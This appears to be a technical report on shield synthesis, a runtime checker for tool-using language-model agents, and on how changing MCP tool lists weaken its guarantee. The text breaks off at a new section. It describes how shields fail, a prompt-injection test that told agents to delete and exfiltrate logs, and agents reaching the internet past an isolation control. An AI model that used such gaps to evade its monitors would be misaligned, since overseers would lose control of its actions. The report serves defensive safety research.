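# Shield synthesis when an agent's tools change at runtime

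## What is a shield, and why does it need to know the agent's tools in advance?

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts by calling tools. A tool is a software function with a name, a description and typed arguments. For example, `read_file` takes a path and returns the text stored there. The user gives the agent a task in ordinary language. The model then proposes a call, the surrounding program executes it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model stops. Some calls are irreversible, such as deleting a database or wiring money to the wrong account. An agent may make such a call by mistake, or because an attacker has hidden instructions in a document the model reads, which is called prompt injection.

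A shield is a checker that sits between an agent and its tools. It allows a proposed call only if the agent can still obey a given safety rule afterwards, whatever the tools return and whatever else happens. Before the agent starts work, an algorithm computes these verdicts from a formal statement of the rule and a model of what every available action can do. Researchers call this computation shield synthesis.

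*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the technique for hardware. It was meant for circuits too complex to verify and for components from outside suppliers whose source code the buyer never sees. A second, much smaller circuit monitors the design's inputs and outputs, and changes an output only when necessary to enforce a critical rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions before each choice, or waits for the choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Neither method requires knowledge of how the guarded system works inside. This makes language models an obvious candidate for shielding, since nobody can tell from a model's weights which calls it will make.

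### The safety game

Shield synthesis treats the agent's situation as a game against its environment, which stands for everything the agent does not control: file systems, remote servers, other users, chance. In the version that Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, use, the agent moves and the environment answers, which suits tool calls well. The game consists of

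- a finite set Q of states;
- a finite set A of actions, also called the action alphabet;
- for each state q and action a, a non-empty set T(q, a) of states that can come next;
- a set F of safe states.

On each turn the agent picks an action a from A, and the environment picks the next state from T(q, a). The agent loses if the play ever leaves F. The environment plays the opponent, even when it is something harmless like a file server, because the guarantee has to hold for the worst outcome in the model, however improbable.

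A state can be safe and still hopeless, like that of a car that has not yet hit the wall but can no longer brake in time. So the algorithm has to separate the safe states from which the agent can stay safe for good from those where it can't. It does this with an operator called CPre, short for "controllable predecessor". Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, define it, up to notation, as follows. For any set S of states,

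CPre(S) = { q ∈ Q : there is an action a ∈ A with T(q, a) ⊆ S }.

CPre(S) is the set of states in which the agent has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in S. An action that usually, but not always, leads into S does not count.

The algorithm begins with all the safe states and repeatedly throws out those that fail this test:

W₀ = F, and then Wᵢ₊₁ = F ∩ CPre(Wᵢ).

Each round can only remove states, and there are finitely many, so eventually a round removes none. The remaining states form the winning region W. This is the largest set of safe states that the procedure leaves unchanged, called its greatest fixed point within F.

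W contains exactly the states from which the agent can guarantee safety forever. From any state in W, the agent has an action whose outcomes all lie in W, so it can keep choosing such actions indefinitely. In a state that the algorithm removed in round 1, every action has at least one unsafe outcome, so the environment can force a violation in one step. In a state removed in round 2, every action has an outcome that is either unsafe or already removed, so the environment needs at most two steps. The same argument covers every later round. Outside W, the agent may avoid a violation by luck, but no strategy guarantees that it will.

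The computation is fast relative to the size of the model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the same procedure in terms of dangerous states, starting with the unsafe states and working backwards to find the rest. This takes time linear in the size of the game graph, though the graph can be very large.

With W in hand, the shield takes one more line. In state q it permits

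P(q) = { a ∈ A : T(q, a) ⊆ W }

and blocks everything else. This shield is *nonblocking*: in every state of W it permits at least one action, because a state without one would have failed the CPre test. It is also *maximally permissive*, which means that it permits every action that keeps the system in W. Corsi and colleagues note that for a safety rule exactly one controller has both properties, so there is no design choice left about which actions to permit. If the starting state lies outside W, no shield exists for that rule and that model, and the engineer has to relax the rule or change what the agent can do.

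Maximal permissiveness is relative to the model, though. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, in the sense that every action it blocks could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. The same action may be safe in the real environment, so a shield built from a crude model blocks harmless calls even though the theorem holds.

### A link that the agent must revoke in time

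Suppose an agent can share a file through a public link, under the following rule: it must revoke the link no later than the second call after opening it. The agent has three tools, `open_link`, `revoke_link` and `read_file`. Four states are enough:

- N: there is no public link;
- L2: a link is open and the agent has two calls left in which to revoke it;
- L1: a link is open and one call is left;
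- X: the agent has broken the rule.

Calling `open_link` in N leads to L2. Calling `revoke_link` in L2 or L1 leads back to N. Any other call in L2 or L1, including `read_file` or a repeated `open_link`, uses up one of the remaining calls, so it takes L2 to L1 and L1 to X. Calling `read_file` or `revoke_link` in N changes nothing. No call leads out of X.

The rule concerns a sequence of calls, but the shield checks only the current state. This works because L2 and L1 store the part of the history that the rule depends on. Cano and colleagues use a general form of this method. If a rule depends on the last few states, they make those states part of the current one and then solve an ordinary safety game.

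The safe states are N, L2 and L1, so W₀ = {N, L2, L1}. The agent can call `read_file` in N and stay there, and it can call `revoke_link` in L2 or L1 and return to N. All three states therefore pass the test, so the first round removes nothing and the winning region is W₀. The next table shows the outcome of each call and whether the shield allows it.

| State | `open_link` | `revoke_link` | `read_file` |
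|---|---|---|---|
| N | L2, permitted | N, permitted | N, permitted |
| L2 | L1, permitted | N, permitted | L1, permitted |
| L1 | X, blocked | N, permitted | X, blocked |

In N and L2 the agent may do as it likes. In L1 the shield permits `revoke_link` and nothing else.

When an agent proposes a forbidden call, such as `read_file` in L1, a shield could substitute a safe action, as a shield for a robot might. For a language model it is more natural to refuse the call and ask again, as Baheri and Wei (2026) do in the language-model experiments in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*. A refused call changes nothing in the environment and does not count as a step. After the fourth refusal in a row, their system executes HALT, a special action that hands control to a human. They assume that stopping is always safe, which is doubtful in the link example. The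 rule there counts calls, not minutes, so an agent can halt in L1 and leave the file public without breaking the rule.

### How a shield differs from a rule checker

Many checkers for language-model agents are simpler than shields. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) lists several, including AgentSpec, which checks each action against customizable rules, and Progent, which sets the agent's tool privileges for each task.

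A checker that judges only the present call cannot enforce the link rule, because reading a file is harmless in itself and whether to block it depends on the two previous calls. Bloem and colleagues make the same point with a traffic light at a crossing. A fixed table of forbidden outputs can stop both roads from showing green at once, but it cannot enforce the rule that both lights must be red before green passes from one road to the other, because that depends on which road had green before.

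Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), closes part of the gap by keeping a trace of the calls so far and checking whether the trace would still comply with the specification after the proposed call. In the link example, even a checker that tests only whether the extended trace breaks the rule would allow and block the same calls as the shield. The winning region there contains all the safe states, so the agent never reaches a state where the rule is still unbroken but a violation has become unavoidable.

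Lookahead matters when such points exist. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a water tank whose level must stay below 100 liters. The inflow can reach 2 liters a second, the outflow may be zero, and once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds to limit wear. With 95 liters in the tank, opening the valve breaks no rule, so a checker based only on past events would allow it. Three seconds later the tank may hold 101 liters, and the controller could not have prevented this without breaking the valve rule. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve at any level above 93 liters. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of lookahead to tool-using agents, blocking calls that violate a requirement "immediately or later unavoidably".

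A checker that only decides whether a call breaks a rule right now needs the call, the rule and perhaps the history. Because a shield looks ahead, it also needs information about what the agent will be able to do after the call.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes nothing about the agent. It covers every sequence of permitted actions, so it holds whether a careful planner, a confused model or an attacker chooses them. Baheri and Wei tested this in a file-system sandbox with the tools `read`, `chmod`, `write`, `delete` and `send`, plus HALT. They built one shield from the logs of a scripted agent and used it with seven controllers: the script, and open-weight Qwen2.5 models of three sizes at two sampling temperatures. In some episodes a hidden instruction told the agent to delete the production logs and mail them out. The worst controller ended 84.7% of its episodes in an unsafe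 state without the shield, but with it none of the seven did so in 1,050 episodes. The shield also raised one model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because each refusal sent the model back for a confirmation it had skipped. Their guarantee is weaker than that of the safety game because it only bounds the probability of harm within a limited number of calls, but it still holds for any controller.

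Every call has to pass through the shield, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, describes an incident at OpenAI where this failed. Agents in internal evaluations had no direct route to the internet, but they could reach a shared package registry that could make outbound requests on their behalf. In the link example, a general-purpose shell would leave a similar gap if the agent could use it to create a public link without calling `open_link`.

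The model also has to include every outcome that can occur. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment does something that the model rules out, the game counts the agent as the winner from then on, since the proof covers only environments that conform to the model. Baheri and Wei point out that listing outcomes that never occur is always safe and only reduces precision, whereas leaving out a possible outcome breaks the guarantee. In the link example, the model assumes that `revoke_link` always succeeds.

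Finally, the action alphabet A must be complete, so a shield needs to know the tools in advance. Every stage of the computation uses A: CPre checks whether A contains a suitable action, T needs an entry for each action in each state, and the finished shield returns a subset of A. T has no entry for a tool outside A, so the shield cannot determine whether to allow it.

A shield's verdict on one tool also depends on which other tools exist and what they do, so no one can check it by looking at that tool alone. L1 belongs to the winning region only because `revoke_link` is in A; the other two tools both lead from L1 to X. `revoke_link` is also why the shield lets the agent open a link in N or read a file in L2, even though the agent is not calling `revoke_link` at that moment.

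This requirement is easy to meet in traditional software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that enforcement there usually covers a well-defined set of operations, such as an operating system's system calls or a web service's endpoints. Agents have no such set because, in the paper's words, "the action space is open": they combine tools at runtime, visit arbitrary web addresses and produce sequences of operations of any length.

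Engineers can handle part of this problem by sorting tool calls, whose arguments can take endlessly many values, into finitely many types. For example, they can treat a write to a protected directory as a different action from a write elsewhere. Baheri and Wei define A in this way, as a finite catalog of tool-call types. If the sorting captures everything that matters for safety, the theory applies unchanged, but only to that catalog. Their certificate remains valid when the language model is replaced, provided that the interface and permissions, among other things, stay the same. That condition can fail at runtime if the agent gets its tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools.

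## How do an agent's tools change after deployment, and how often?

MCP splits tool use between two programs, a client and a server. The client runs on the agent's side, for instance inside a chat application or a code editor, and passes the model's calls to the server, which offers the tools and executes the calls. The server can be a package on the user's machine or a service on someone else's, and an application can use many servers at once. The people who build an agent often write none of the servers it uses, so other people decide when its tools change.

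### Listing and calling tools

A client finds out which tools a server has by sending it a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a definition of each tool. According to *Tools* (2026), a page of the official Model Context Protocol specification, a definition has a name, a description, an input schema that gives the arguments and their types, and optional fields such as annotations about the tool's behavior. It does not include the tool's code. The client shows the definitions to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns the result.

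Anyone building a shield for such an agent would write the action alphabet from these definitions. But the specification allows the tool list to change. If a server has declared that it announces changes, it should send the message `notifications/tools/list_changed` whenever its list changes. The message contains no tools and does not identify what changed, so the client has to request the list again and compare it with the old one. In the specification, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement, so a client can't count on receiving the message.

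### The revision of July 28, 2026

In the previous version of the Model Context Protocol, client and server began with a handshake. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client attached to every later request. This let a server offer each connection its own list of tools. The new revision removed both the handshake and the session. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request now carries everything needed to answer it, so any copy of a server can respond. Tool lists no longer vary per connection, according to the protocol's changelog. They may still depend on the caller's credentials.

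This makes shielding a little easier. Reconnecting can no longer change the action alphabet by itself, and two agents with the same permissions should get the same tool list if they ask at the same time, although the list can still be different an hour later.

A client now receives notifications only if it opens a stream for them. It sends a `subscriptions/listen` request with `toolsListChanged` set, and the server keeps the response open as the stream. The server's first message on the stream lists which of the requested notifications it will send, according to the Model Context Protocol page on subscriptions.

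A client with an open stream can still miss a change. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, part of the documentation for the official Python library, warns that the server does not store notifications for disconnected clients. After a break, the client has to open a new stream and fetch the list again. Large services also run several copies of a server, and each stream connects to one of them. Unless the developers have linked the copies, a change announced by another copy doesn't reach the stream, and no error appears. Developers can also switch notifications off altogether.

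The revision therefore adds a second mechanism, which needs no open stream. Every reply to `tools/list` must include a number called `ttlMs`, for "time to live in milliseconds". The client may treat the list as fresh as long as

now < t_received + ttlMs,

where t_received is the time at which the reply arrived. The accepted Model Context Protocol proposal for this feature gives two main reasons for it. Many clients and servers have trouble keeping streams open, and notifications give no indication of how stable a list is. However, Model Context Protocol's *Caching* calls the number a "freshness hint, not a guarantee". A server can send a list with a lifetime of an hour and change its tools one second later.

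Suppose the file-sharing server from the earlier example sends its tool list at 12:00 with a `ttlMs` of 300,000 (five minutes). At 12:02 the operator removes `revoke_link`. The client needs the list at 12:03 and again at 12:07.

| Time | Without a notification | With a notification |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The client fetches the list and keeps a copy. | The client fetches the list and keeps a copy. |
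| 12:02 | The server drops `revoke_link`. The client's copy is now wrong. | The server drops `revoke_link` and notifies the client, which discards its copy. |
| 12:03 | The client uses its copy, which still contains `revoke_link`. | The client fetches the new list. |
| 12:05 | The copy expires, but the client does not fetch anything yet. | Nothing happens. |
| 12:07 | The client fetches the new list. | The client uses the list from 12:03, which stays fresh until 12:08. |

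Without the notification, the client holds an outdated list for five minutes. It would have kept that list longer if it had not needed it at 12:07, because the specification advises clients to check the list's freshness when they need it, not to fetch it on a timer. If the client called `revoke_link` in the meantime, it would get an "unknown tool" error, which it may treat as a reason to fetch the list early. A call to an edited tool returns no such error if the tool still accepts the old arguments.

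Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* explains that servers built with the Python library send a `ttlMs` of 0 by default, so their lists expire immediately. The library's client never keeps a list for more than 24 hours, even if the server suggests a longer time. A request that coincides with a notification can still get the old list once more.

A server may deliver a long tool list in pages, and the specification does not guarantee that the pages are consistent with each other. If the tools change between two page requests, the client may see duplicates or gaps and can end up with a list that the server never had at any single moment. A shield computed from that list would have the wrong action alphabet from the start.

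Most servers have yet to adopt the revision. For *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 1,000 remote servers from the official public MCP registry and contacted them without credentials on October 24 and November 24. In November they could identify the protocol version of 549 servers, and 400 of those (72.9%) responded only to the old handshake, compared with 79.7% in October. For now, a client must handle many servers that send no `ttlMs` and may still offer each session a different tool list.

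### Kinds of change

In the simplest kind of change, a user connects a new server and all its tools join the agent's list at once. They all leave when the user disconnects it. Names can clash, since two servers may both offer a tool called `search`. The specification recommends that clients add a prefix to tell them apart, but the name a server reports for itself may not be unique either. A shield that identifies tools by name alone could therefore apply one tool's rules to another.

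The developers of a server also add, remove and edit tools. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, sorted such changes into 18 patterns. They looked at downloadable packages and at hosted servers, and the same six patterns were the most common in both:

- a new description of a tool;
- a new tool;
- a new description of a parameter;
- a new optional parameter;
- a replacement for an existing tool;
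- a new tool description together with a new optional parameter.

A small edit to a tool can have a large effect. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's own MCP server. Its `create_repository` tool has an optional argument that makes the new repository private. If the caller leaves it out, version 1.3.0 creates a public repository and version 1.4.0 creates a private one. The same call can therefore publish an agent's code under the older version but not the newer one.

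In that example the definition changed along with the behavior, so a client could have noticed the change by comparing the two lists. Sometimes only the code changes, as in the same paper's example of DBHub, a database server with a read-only mode. In that mode, version 0.22.2 lets a certain call modify the database and version 0.22.6 rejects the call, but the tool's published schema is the same in both. A client that fetches the list before every call would still miss this change, because `tools/list` returns only definitions.

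An operator can also replace the whole server behind a name. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) found 370 servers in the official registry that had moved to a different host but kept their registry name. Kraishan expects most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a migration from a hostile takeover.

Other tools appear because of something the user or the agent does. A server may show a tool only to callers whose login permits its use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mentions code-editor servers that could offer different tools depending on the open file's type, and plug-in systems that load tools from outside registries at runtime. Some developers load tools on demand to save space in the model's context. The agent then starts with a single search tool, and the server registers the others when the agent needs them.

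The official Python library's documentation has an example in which one tool creates another. When the agent calls `enable_reports`, the server adds a tool called `sprint_report` and notifies its subscribers. On a strict reading, this breaks the specification's rule that the list must not vary "as a side effect of other requests on the connection". But the rule may only be meant to prevent differences between connections, and `sprint_report` becomes available to every client of that server.

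An agent that can write and run code can make its own tools. It might write a function, register it on a server it controls, and then call it like any other tool. Such a tool has no developer release or registry entry. If the agent instead writes a script and runs it through a shell it already has, its tool list does not change, even though it can now do something new in a single call.

### Which clients act on notifications

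Clients differ in whether they respond to a notification that tools have changed. In the forum post *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a user of Cursor's command-line coding agent reports that it ignores the notification, so new tools become available only after the user restarts the session and can't be loaded on demand. Users of the code editor Zed used to have to restart the server to get new tools. Sørnes and Zubiaga, in *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, changed Zed to reload the tools automatically when the notification arrives.

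The Python library deletes its saved copy of the list when a notification arrives, but the application must first open a stream to receive notifications. According to the documentation of the official TypeScript library, also from the Model Context Protocol project, notifications under the new revision arrive only on a stream that the client has opened. Some servers don't send notifications. GitLab's *Implement MCP List Changed Notification handler endpoint* is a request to add them to its MCP server.

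Reloading the list also doesn't determine whether the user should approve an edited tool again. *SchemaCaps* (2026) found no documentation of what happens in Claude Desktop or Cursor when a tool changes after approval.

A client that ignores notifications is not necessarily worse for a shield, because if it keeps the tool list from the start of the session, the model gets no new tools halfway through a task. But the server can still remove a tool or change what it does, and the client will go on presenting the old definition to the model and the shield.

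### Measured rates of change

Researchers have measured changes in published packages, in registry entries for servers, and in the responses of running servers. Measuring one of these doesn't replace measuring the others, because a developer can publish a new package that users never install, and the operator of a remote service can change its tools without updating its registry entry.

The main evidence on packages comes from Liu and colleagues. They collected 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and compared each server's first version with its latest. By the latest version, more than half of the original tools had either changed (32.5%) or been removed (22.1%).

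The comparison covers each package's whole release history, so it does not give a monthly rate. Some histories are longer than others, but all are shorter than two years because MCP is so new. New descriptions were among the most common edits, so many of the changed tools may work exactly as before. Liu and colleagues started with 1,461 packages and dropped those they could not get to run, so the remaining packages may not be typical.

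They also tested 1,869 hosted servers on the platform Smithery every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. When a server stops working, the agent loses all of that server's tools at once, whatever the latest tool list contains.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect on agents by having a language model rewrite 123 servers to imitate the changes they had observed, then running 12 models on 201 tasks with the old and new versions. Task completion scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both now older models. Additions and modifications caused most of the decline, while removing redundant tools had little effect. The benchmark measures task completion and planning, so it doesn't show whether the agents became less safe.

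In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) reconstructed 120 snapshots of the registry taken between April 30 and July 28, 2026, covering 19,099 servers. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the entries changed in some way, but only 3.3% changed their description, a blurb of at most 100 characters about the whole server. The entries contain no tool definitions, so Bharti could not observe changes to the tools themselves.

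Bharti's data also show how easy it is to overestimate the rate. On a median day, 1.47% of entries changed. If each day's changes hit servers at random, the share changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%,

three times the measured figure. The calculation fails because the same servers change again and again. The most active 5% produced 61% of all changes, while three quarters of the servers never changed during the study. New servers were the least stable. In one group that Bharti followed from its arrival, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. An engineer who wants a stable action alphabet would do well to avoid servers that are only a few days old.

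Kraishan's much higher figure for the same registry counts only servers with more than one published version. In a snapshot from August 2026, 51.1% of those 8,900 servers had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. That is 21% of all 21,643 servers in the registry, over a history of up to eleven months. Kraishan also found no tool definitions in any of the 72,606 version records, because the registry's format has no place for them. A shield therefore can't use the registry to find out whether a tool has changed.

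There is much less evidence about running servers. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same tool calls over 77 days and found seven tools whose responses had drifted without a change in the pinned version. A different response does not necessarily mean that the tool behaves differently. The count excludes a tool that lists the directories a file server may access, because its output changed only when the researchers' own computer did. Even that change could matter for a shield whose model contained the old directories.

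### Changes during a task

None of these studies measured how often a tool list changes while an agent is working. Liu and colleagues tested hosted servers once a week, which is too seldom to catch a change within a session. Wang and colleagues came closer, though they were testing whether the tool list depended on the features that the client declared. They requested the list twice from servers that supported the new revision, and the tool names matched in all 95 successful pairs in October and all 108 in November. But the two requests were only moments apart, and they compared only the tools' names.

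Bharti's daily rate allows a crude guess at how often tools change during a task. Suppose an agent uses ten servers picked at random from the registry, and their tools change as often as their registry entries. On average, 0.147 of the ten would change per day, or about 0.006 per hour, so a change would occur during roughly one in 160 hour-long tasks. The true figure could be much lower, because a new version number alone can change an entry, and a package on the user's machine normally keeps running the version the user started. It could also be higher, because operators of remote services can change tools without updating the registry.

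The guess covers only changes that developers make on their own schedule. An agent's available tools also change during tasks, by design, when it logs in, loads tools on demand or writes new ones. An agent that starts with one search tool and loads the rest as needed will change its action alphabet in almost every task, even if developers never update a server.

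## What does each kind of change do to the shield's guarantee?

After the tools change, the old shield still permits and blocks calls in the way that was correct for the old tool list. It permits a call only if every outcome lies in the winning region W, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. Which of its decisions are now wrong depends on whether W has grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

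### Adding, removing and altering tools

We derive the proofs for tools here using only the definition of CPre. We call a set S of safe states *self-sustaining* if S ⊆ CPre(S), meaning that in every state of S the agent has an action whose outcomes all lie in S. *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers* (2019) defines a "winning set" by essentially this property, and also requires the set to contain the starting states.

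W is the largest self-sustaining set. It is self-sustaining because the algorithm stops only when every remaining state passes the CPre test. It is the largest because the algorithm never removes a state that belongs to a self-sustaining set S. All of S is present at the start, so each state in S has an action whose outcomes are all present too. All of S therefore survives the first round and, by the same argument, every later one.

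**When a server adds a tool b that the shield can block, the winning region never shrinks**, because the agent never has to call b. In each state of the old region W, the action that kept the agent in W still exists and has the same outcomes. The old W is therefore still self-sustaining, and the new region contains it. This holds even if b can lead to states that the old model did not have.

**Removing a tool never enlarges the winning region W.** Any set of states that is self-sustaining with the shorter tool list is also self-sustaining with the longer one, so the winning region for the shorter list lies inside the region for the longer one. W stays the same exactly when every state in it has an action from the remaining tools that keeps the agent in W. For example, if two servers each offer a reliable way to revoke links, losing one of them does not shrink W.

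Changing a tool's effect amounts to removing the old version and adding the new one. Removal can shrink W and addition can enlarge it, so W may end up larger or smaller, but it always contains the states that would be winning without the tool. If the edit only adds possible outcomes, W can't grow, because fewer sets of states contain all of the action's outcomes; likewise, W can't shrink if the edit only removes outcomes.

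An edit that seems to make a tool safer can add a dangerous outcome. For example, when a server starts to reject some calls, each rejection is a new outcome in the model, and that outcome may be dangerous if the agent needs the rejected call to undo something.

### Events that the shield cannot block

Some changes affect the agent's safety without adding anything to its tool list, such as when another program starts to work on the same files. Supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering from the 1980s, can describe these changes because it distinguishes *controllable* events, which a supervisor can disable, from *uncontrollable* events, which it can't. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (Felli, Yadav and Sardina, 2016) gives the example of an industrial machine. Its user decides when to switch it on, operate it or dismantle it, but it may break down by itself while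 running. A supervisor that lets the machine run can enforce a rule against dismantling it, but not a rule against breakdowns.

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, apply the theory to language-model agents. They count an agent's tool calls, messages and memory writes as controllable, and tool results, human decisions, incoming messages and incidents as uncontrollable. The safety game already covers tool results, since T(q, a) lists every outcome of a call. For what happens between calls, it needs a set U of uncontrollable events. Let T(q, u) be the set of states to which event u can lead from q, which is empty if u cannot occur there. The test becomes

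CPre_U(S) = { q ∈ CPre(S) : T(q, u) ⊆ S for every u ∈ U }.

A state now passes if at least one action keeps the system in S and every event does too. Unlike a new action, which gives a state another way to pass, a new event adds a requirement. Any set that is self-sustaining with the new event is also self-sustaining without it, so **adding an uncontrollable event never enlarges the winning region**. The proofs about tools still hold as long as U stays the same.

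Gu and Zhu state a closely related result, that enlarging the set of uncontrollable events "removes safe supervisors and adds none". They mean an event already in the model that the shield turns out not to control. In this report's terms, the event moves from A to U. Removing it from A and adding it to U can each shrink W, but neither can enlarge it.

Their main example shows how much this can matter. An agent releases software, and no release may go live during a freeze, which an incident can trigger at any time. The example has two versions, and the agent has the same tools in both. In the first, the supervisor can stop a rollout that has already started, and the agent can deploy. In the second, which is more realistic, the infrastructure completes a started rollout by itself. An incident followed by a completion then breaks the rule, so every state with a rollout under way is outside the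 safe region, and no safe supervisor permits any deployment. Gu and Zhu solve the problem by splitting the rollout in two, with a final publishing step that the supervisor can refuse.

| Change, with everything else fixed | Winning region | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Add a tool that the shield can block | Same or larger | Derived here |
| Remove a tool | Same or smaller | Derived here |
| Add an uncontrollable event | Same or smaller | Derived here; Gu and Zhu state a related result |
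| Alter a tool's effect | Either direction | Derived here, as a removal plus an addition |

"Everything else" means the rule, the effects of all other tools, and the uncontrollable events. Real changes often alter some of these too. For example, a new server may bring a useful tool and a background job that republishes shared files, so the region can shrink even though the agent has gained a tool.

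The table covers only safety. Gu and Zhu also require that the agent can always finish its task. Supervisory control theory calls this "nonblocking", and it is a stronger requirement than leaving the agent at least one permitted action. Under this requirement, an extra uncontrollable event can help. In one version of the release model, an agent that held an approval during a freeze could not finish its task, so the supervisor permitted no deployment. When Gu and Zhu added an event that lifts the freeze, the supervisor permitted deployment.

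### The link example under each change

In the file-sharing example, the agent must revoke a public link within two calls of opening it. When the agent's tools are `open_link`, `revoke_link` and `read_file`, the winning region is {N, L2, L1}. In N, no link is open. In L2 and L1, a link is open and the agent has two calls or one call left to revoke it. The winning region excludes X, the state in which the rule has been broken.

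**The server removes `revoke_link`.** Both remaining calls lead from L1 to X, so the first round removes L1. Both lead from L2 to L1, so the second round removes L2. N survives because `read_file` stays there. The region is now {N}, and the shield has to block `open_link`, which leads out of it, even though `open_link` itself hasn't changed.

**`revoke_link` may fail.** Suppose a failed attempt counts as a call. From L2, `revoke_link` now leads to N or L1, and from L1 to N or X. The first round removes L1 and the second removes L2, so the region is again {N}. In the safety game, having an unreliable way to revoke links is therefore no better than having none, however rare the failures are.

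A probabilistic guarantee would be easier to meet here. Suppose each attempt fails independently with a probability of 1%, and the shield permits only `revoke_link` while a link is open. The agent breaks the rule only if two attempts in a row fail, which has a probability of 0.01% for each link. Baheri and Wei's file-system sandbox limits the agent to ten calls, so it can open at most four links early enough to leave room for two failed attempts. The total risk is therefore at most 0.04%, far below the 5% allowed for their shield in that sandbox.

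**A second agent starts to use the account.** Suppose its calls also count toward the limit but do not pass through the first agent's shield. If the second agent can only read files, it can take L1 to X and L2 to L1, so the region shrinks to {N}. If it can also open links, N is removed in the third round, which leaves the region empty, and no shield on the first agent can enforce the rule. If one shield controlled both agents, the region would still be {N, L2, L1}.

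A system that can do more than refuse calls has another way to restore the guarantee. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) describes a supervisor that can trigger certain events to pre-empt uncontrollable ones. If the software around the first agent could revoke the link on its own in L1, before the second agent's next call went through, all three states would be winning again.

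**The server adds `share_folder`, which also opens a public link.** With a correct model, this is harmless. The new tool has the same effect as `open_link`, the region stays {N, L2, L1}, and the shield permits the call in N and L2. But suppose the shield lets the call through without recording the link, perhaps because it treats every unfamiliar tool like `read_file`. The agent can then make these calls:

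| Call | State according to the shield | Actual state |
|---|---|---|
| `share_folder` | N | L2 |
| `read_file` | N | L1 |
| `read_file` | N | X |

The shield permits all three. Its last decision, on `read_file`, is wrong because the shield is no longer tracking the state correctly, even though `read_file` itself has not changed. So an error about one tool can cause wrong decisions about all the others. Blocking every unknown tool would have prevented this particular sequence.

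Gu and Zhu list the conditions under which safety in the model carries over to the running system. One of them, that every real step matches a step in the model, fails here. They consider the component that translates calls into the model's actions the most error-prone. As a precaution, their system stops admitting calls and alerts a human when it observes an event the model does not allow in the current state. A shield that also monitored the server's own list of open links could have stopped the agent right after `share_folder`. But the precaution doesn't work for events the system never observes.

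### Three ways to fail

A change of tools can cause three different failures:

- the shield permits an unsafe call;
- the shield blocks a safe call;
- no safe call remains.

Which one occurs depends on the change, on the agent's state at that moment, and on whether the old shield or a new one is running. In the earlier example, the server dropped `revoke_link` at 12:02, but the client kept using its old list until 12:05. If the agent is in N at 12:03, the old shield permits `open_link`. The agent then tries twice to revoke the link and gets an "unknown tool" error each time. If the rule counts rejected attempts as calls, the second error breaks the rule, so the old shield has permitted an unsafe call. A new shield computed at 12:02 would have blocked `open_link` and kept the agent safe.

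If the agent was already in L2 at 12:02, a new shield comes too late. L2 lies outside the new region {N}, and every call that still works leads to L1 and then to X, so the new shield permits none of them. Alshiekh and colleagues require a correct shield to always offer at least one action, and they prove that theirs does. Their proof relies on the shield only ever reaching winning states, but suddenly removing a tool can make that false. No choice of shield fixes this, although a procedure for switching between shields might include a way to recover.

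Baheri and Wei exclude this failure by assuming that HALT is always available and safe, though in L2 it would leave the file public. Anand and colleagues' shield for agents that follow company manuals does nearly the opposite. It blocks `done`, the call that ends the agent's work, while the agent still has a duty to fulfill, such as making a booking. If revoking the link were such a duty, an agent in L2 without `revoke_link` could not stop. That seems to describe the agent's situation more accurately, but a human or another process would then have to take over.

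Blocking a safe call is the mildest failure, because the guarantee still holds. If the server restores `revoke_link`, a shield computed without it will keep blocking `open_link`, even though that call is safe again, and the agent can't share files until someone updates the shield.

Gu and Zhu point out that after each refusal the model has to run again to propose another call. They also prove that a maximally permissive shield can cause more refusals than a stricter one, with no upper limit on the ratio. For example, once `revoke_link` is back, the agent can enter L1, where the shield permits only that call. If each proposal there has a 0.9 probability of being forbidden, the agent will get 0.9/0.1 = 9 refusals on average before it revokes the link. So a larger winning region gives the agent more freedom but does not guarantee fewer refusals.

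### When a tool's description is wrong

A misleading description can affect a shielded agent in two ways, and only one of them threatens the guarantee.

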